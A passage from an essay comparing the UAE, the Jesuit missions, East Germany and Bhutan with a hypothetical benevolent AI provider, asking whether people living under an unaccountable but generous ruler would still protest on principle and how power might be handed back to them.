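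People still need a sense of justice to turn some grievances into protests of this kind. Someone who is merely hungry asks for food, while the Emirati petitioners asked for an elected parliament and the East German vote-checkers wanted an honest count. An injury can prompt people to think about principles they then apply to everyone. But if nothing ever went wrong for Anna, she might never have a reason to think about them. She objected to the sect's treatment after the provider had made a serious mistake.

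### How far these rulers were from the standard case

None of these four rulers was fully benevolent, and each depended on its subjects more than the provider would.

| | What the ruler needed from its people | Some of the people it treated badly |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Loyalty, military service and, as oil matters less, productive work | Critics and stateless residents |
| Jesuit missions | Farm work, crafts and defence against slave hunters | Guarani whom mission officials whipped for breaking rules |
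| East Germany | Nearly everyone's labour, and a show of approval at elections | Critics and people who tried to leave |
| Bhutan | Loyalty and labour on public works | Nepali-speaking southerners |

This dependence makes the rulers' generosity hard to interpret. CSIS's *Manufacturing New Loyalties in the UAE* describes how the Emirati state promotes sacrifice and announces which professions it needs most. An Emirati can reasonably see a secure job as one side of an exchange. Anna gets her income from a provider that wants nothing in return, so she might feel more grateful than an Emirati, or less entitled to complain.

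The East German state's dependence on its people's work also gave them some power. In the summer of 1989, tens of thousands escaped through Hungary, and the state could not easily do without their work. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. But if everyone in Anna's town stopped work, the provider could still supply the water and pay the incomes.

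How long each ruler has held power also matters. The UAE in 2011 and East Germany in 1989 were both 40 years old, so each still had older citizens who remembered life before the state was founded. Anna is in a similar position, but her great-grandchildren will not be. The Guarani had lived in the missions for about 140 years when they refused to move, which shows that people can still protest after much longer. But they were objecting to a new injustice, not asking to choose their own priests.

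We hand-picked these four rulers because they partly resemble the provider and some evidence about them survives, so a different set might have led us to a different conclusion. We can use them to reject sweeping claims, such as the claim that people raised under a generous, unaccountable ruler can never judge it by principles. But we can't use them to estimate how often people would do so, or to predict whether Anna would.

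### Whether a competent provider would leave such openings

Rulers who wanted obedience often gave people the means to criticise them. The UAE promoted critical thinking because it needed a modern workforce. The Jesuits taught reading and writing, so mission leaders could send the governor written objections. East Germany told its citizens that they were the real rulers. A provider that needed no workers, soldiers or approval would have no practical reason to do any of this. It would educate people in public affairs only if it cared about their development, or if they asked.

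The AI would also make fewer of the mistakes that led people to protest. It could end shortages, count the rowing club's votes accurately and notice within hours that a household had been wrongly accused. Anna would be better off, but she would see fewer examples of injustice and might come to think that the AI's good conduct needed no checking. She would still have no say, but this injustice would not inconvenience her in daily life.

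In other respects a benevolent provider would leave people more room than these rulers did. It would not jail anyone over a petition, so people could develop their objections openly, teach them to their children and find out how many others shared them. It would also publish its rules, which people could cite against it. But a highly capable provider might answer each petition so well that few people could explain what was still wrong, even if they felt that something was.

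The provider could also follow the Bhutanese king's example and hand over power before anyone demanded it. Bhutan's local assemblies came more than two decades before its first national elections, so people had time to learn. If the provider gave the town control of its reservoir, Anna's neighbours might at first accept that control only because the provider wished them to, but want to keep it after a few dry summers. The provider would have to let them make decisions it disliked, as the king's successor has had to accept governments he did not choose.
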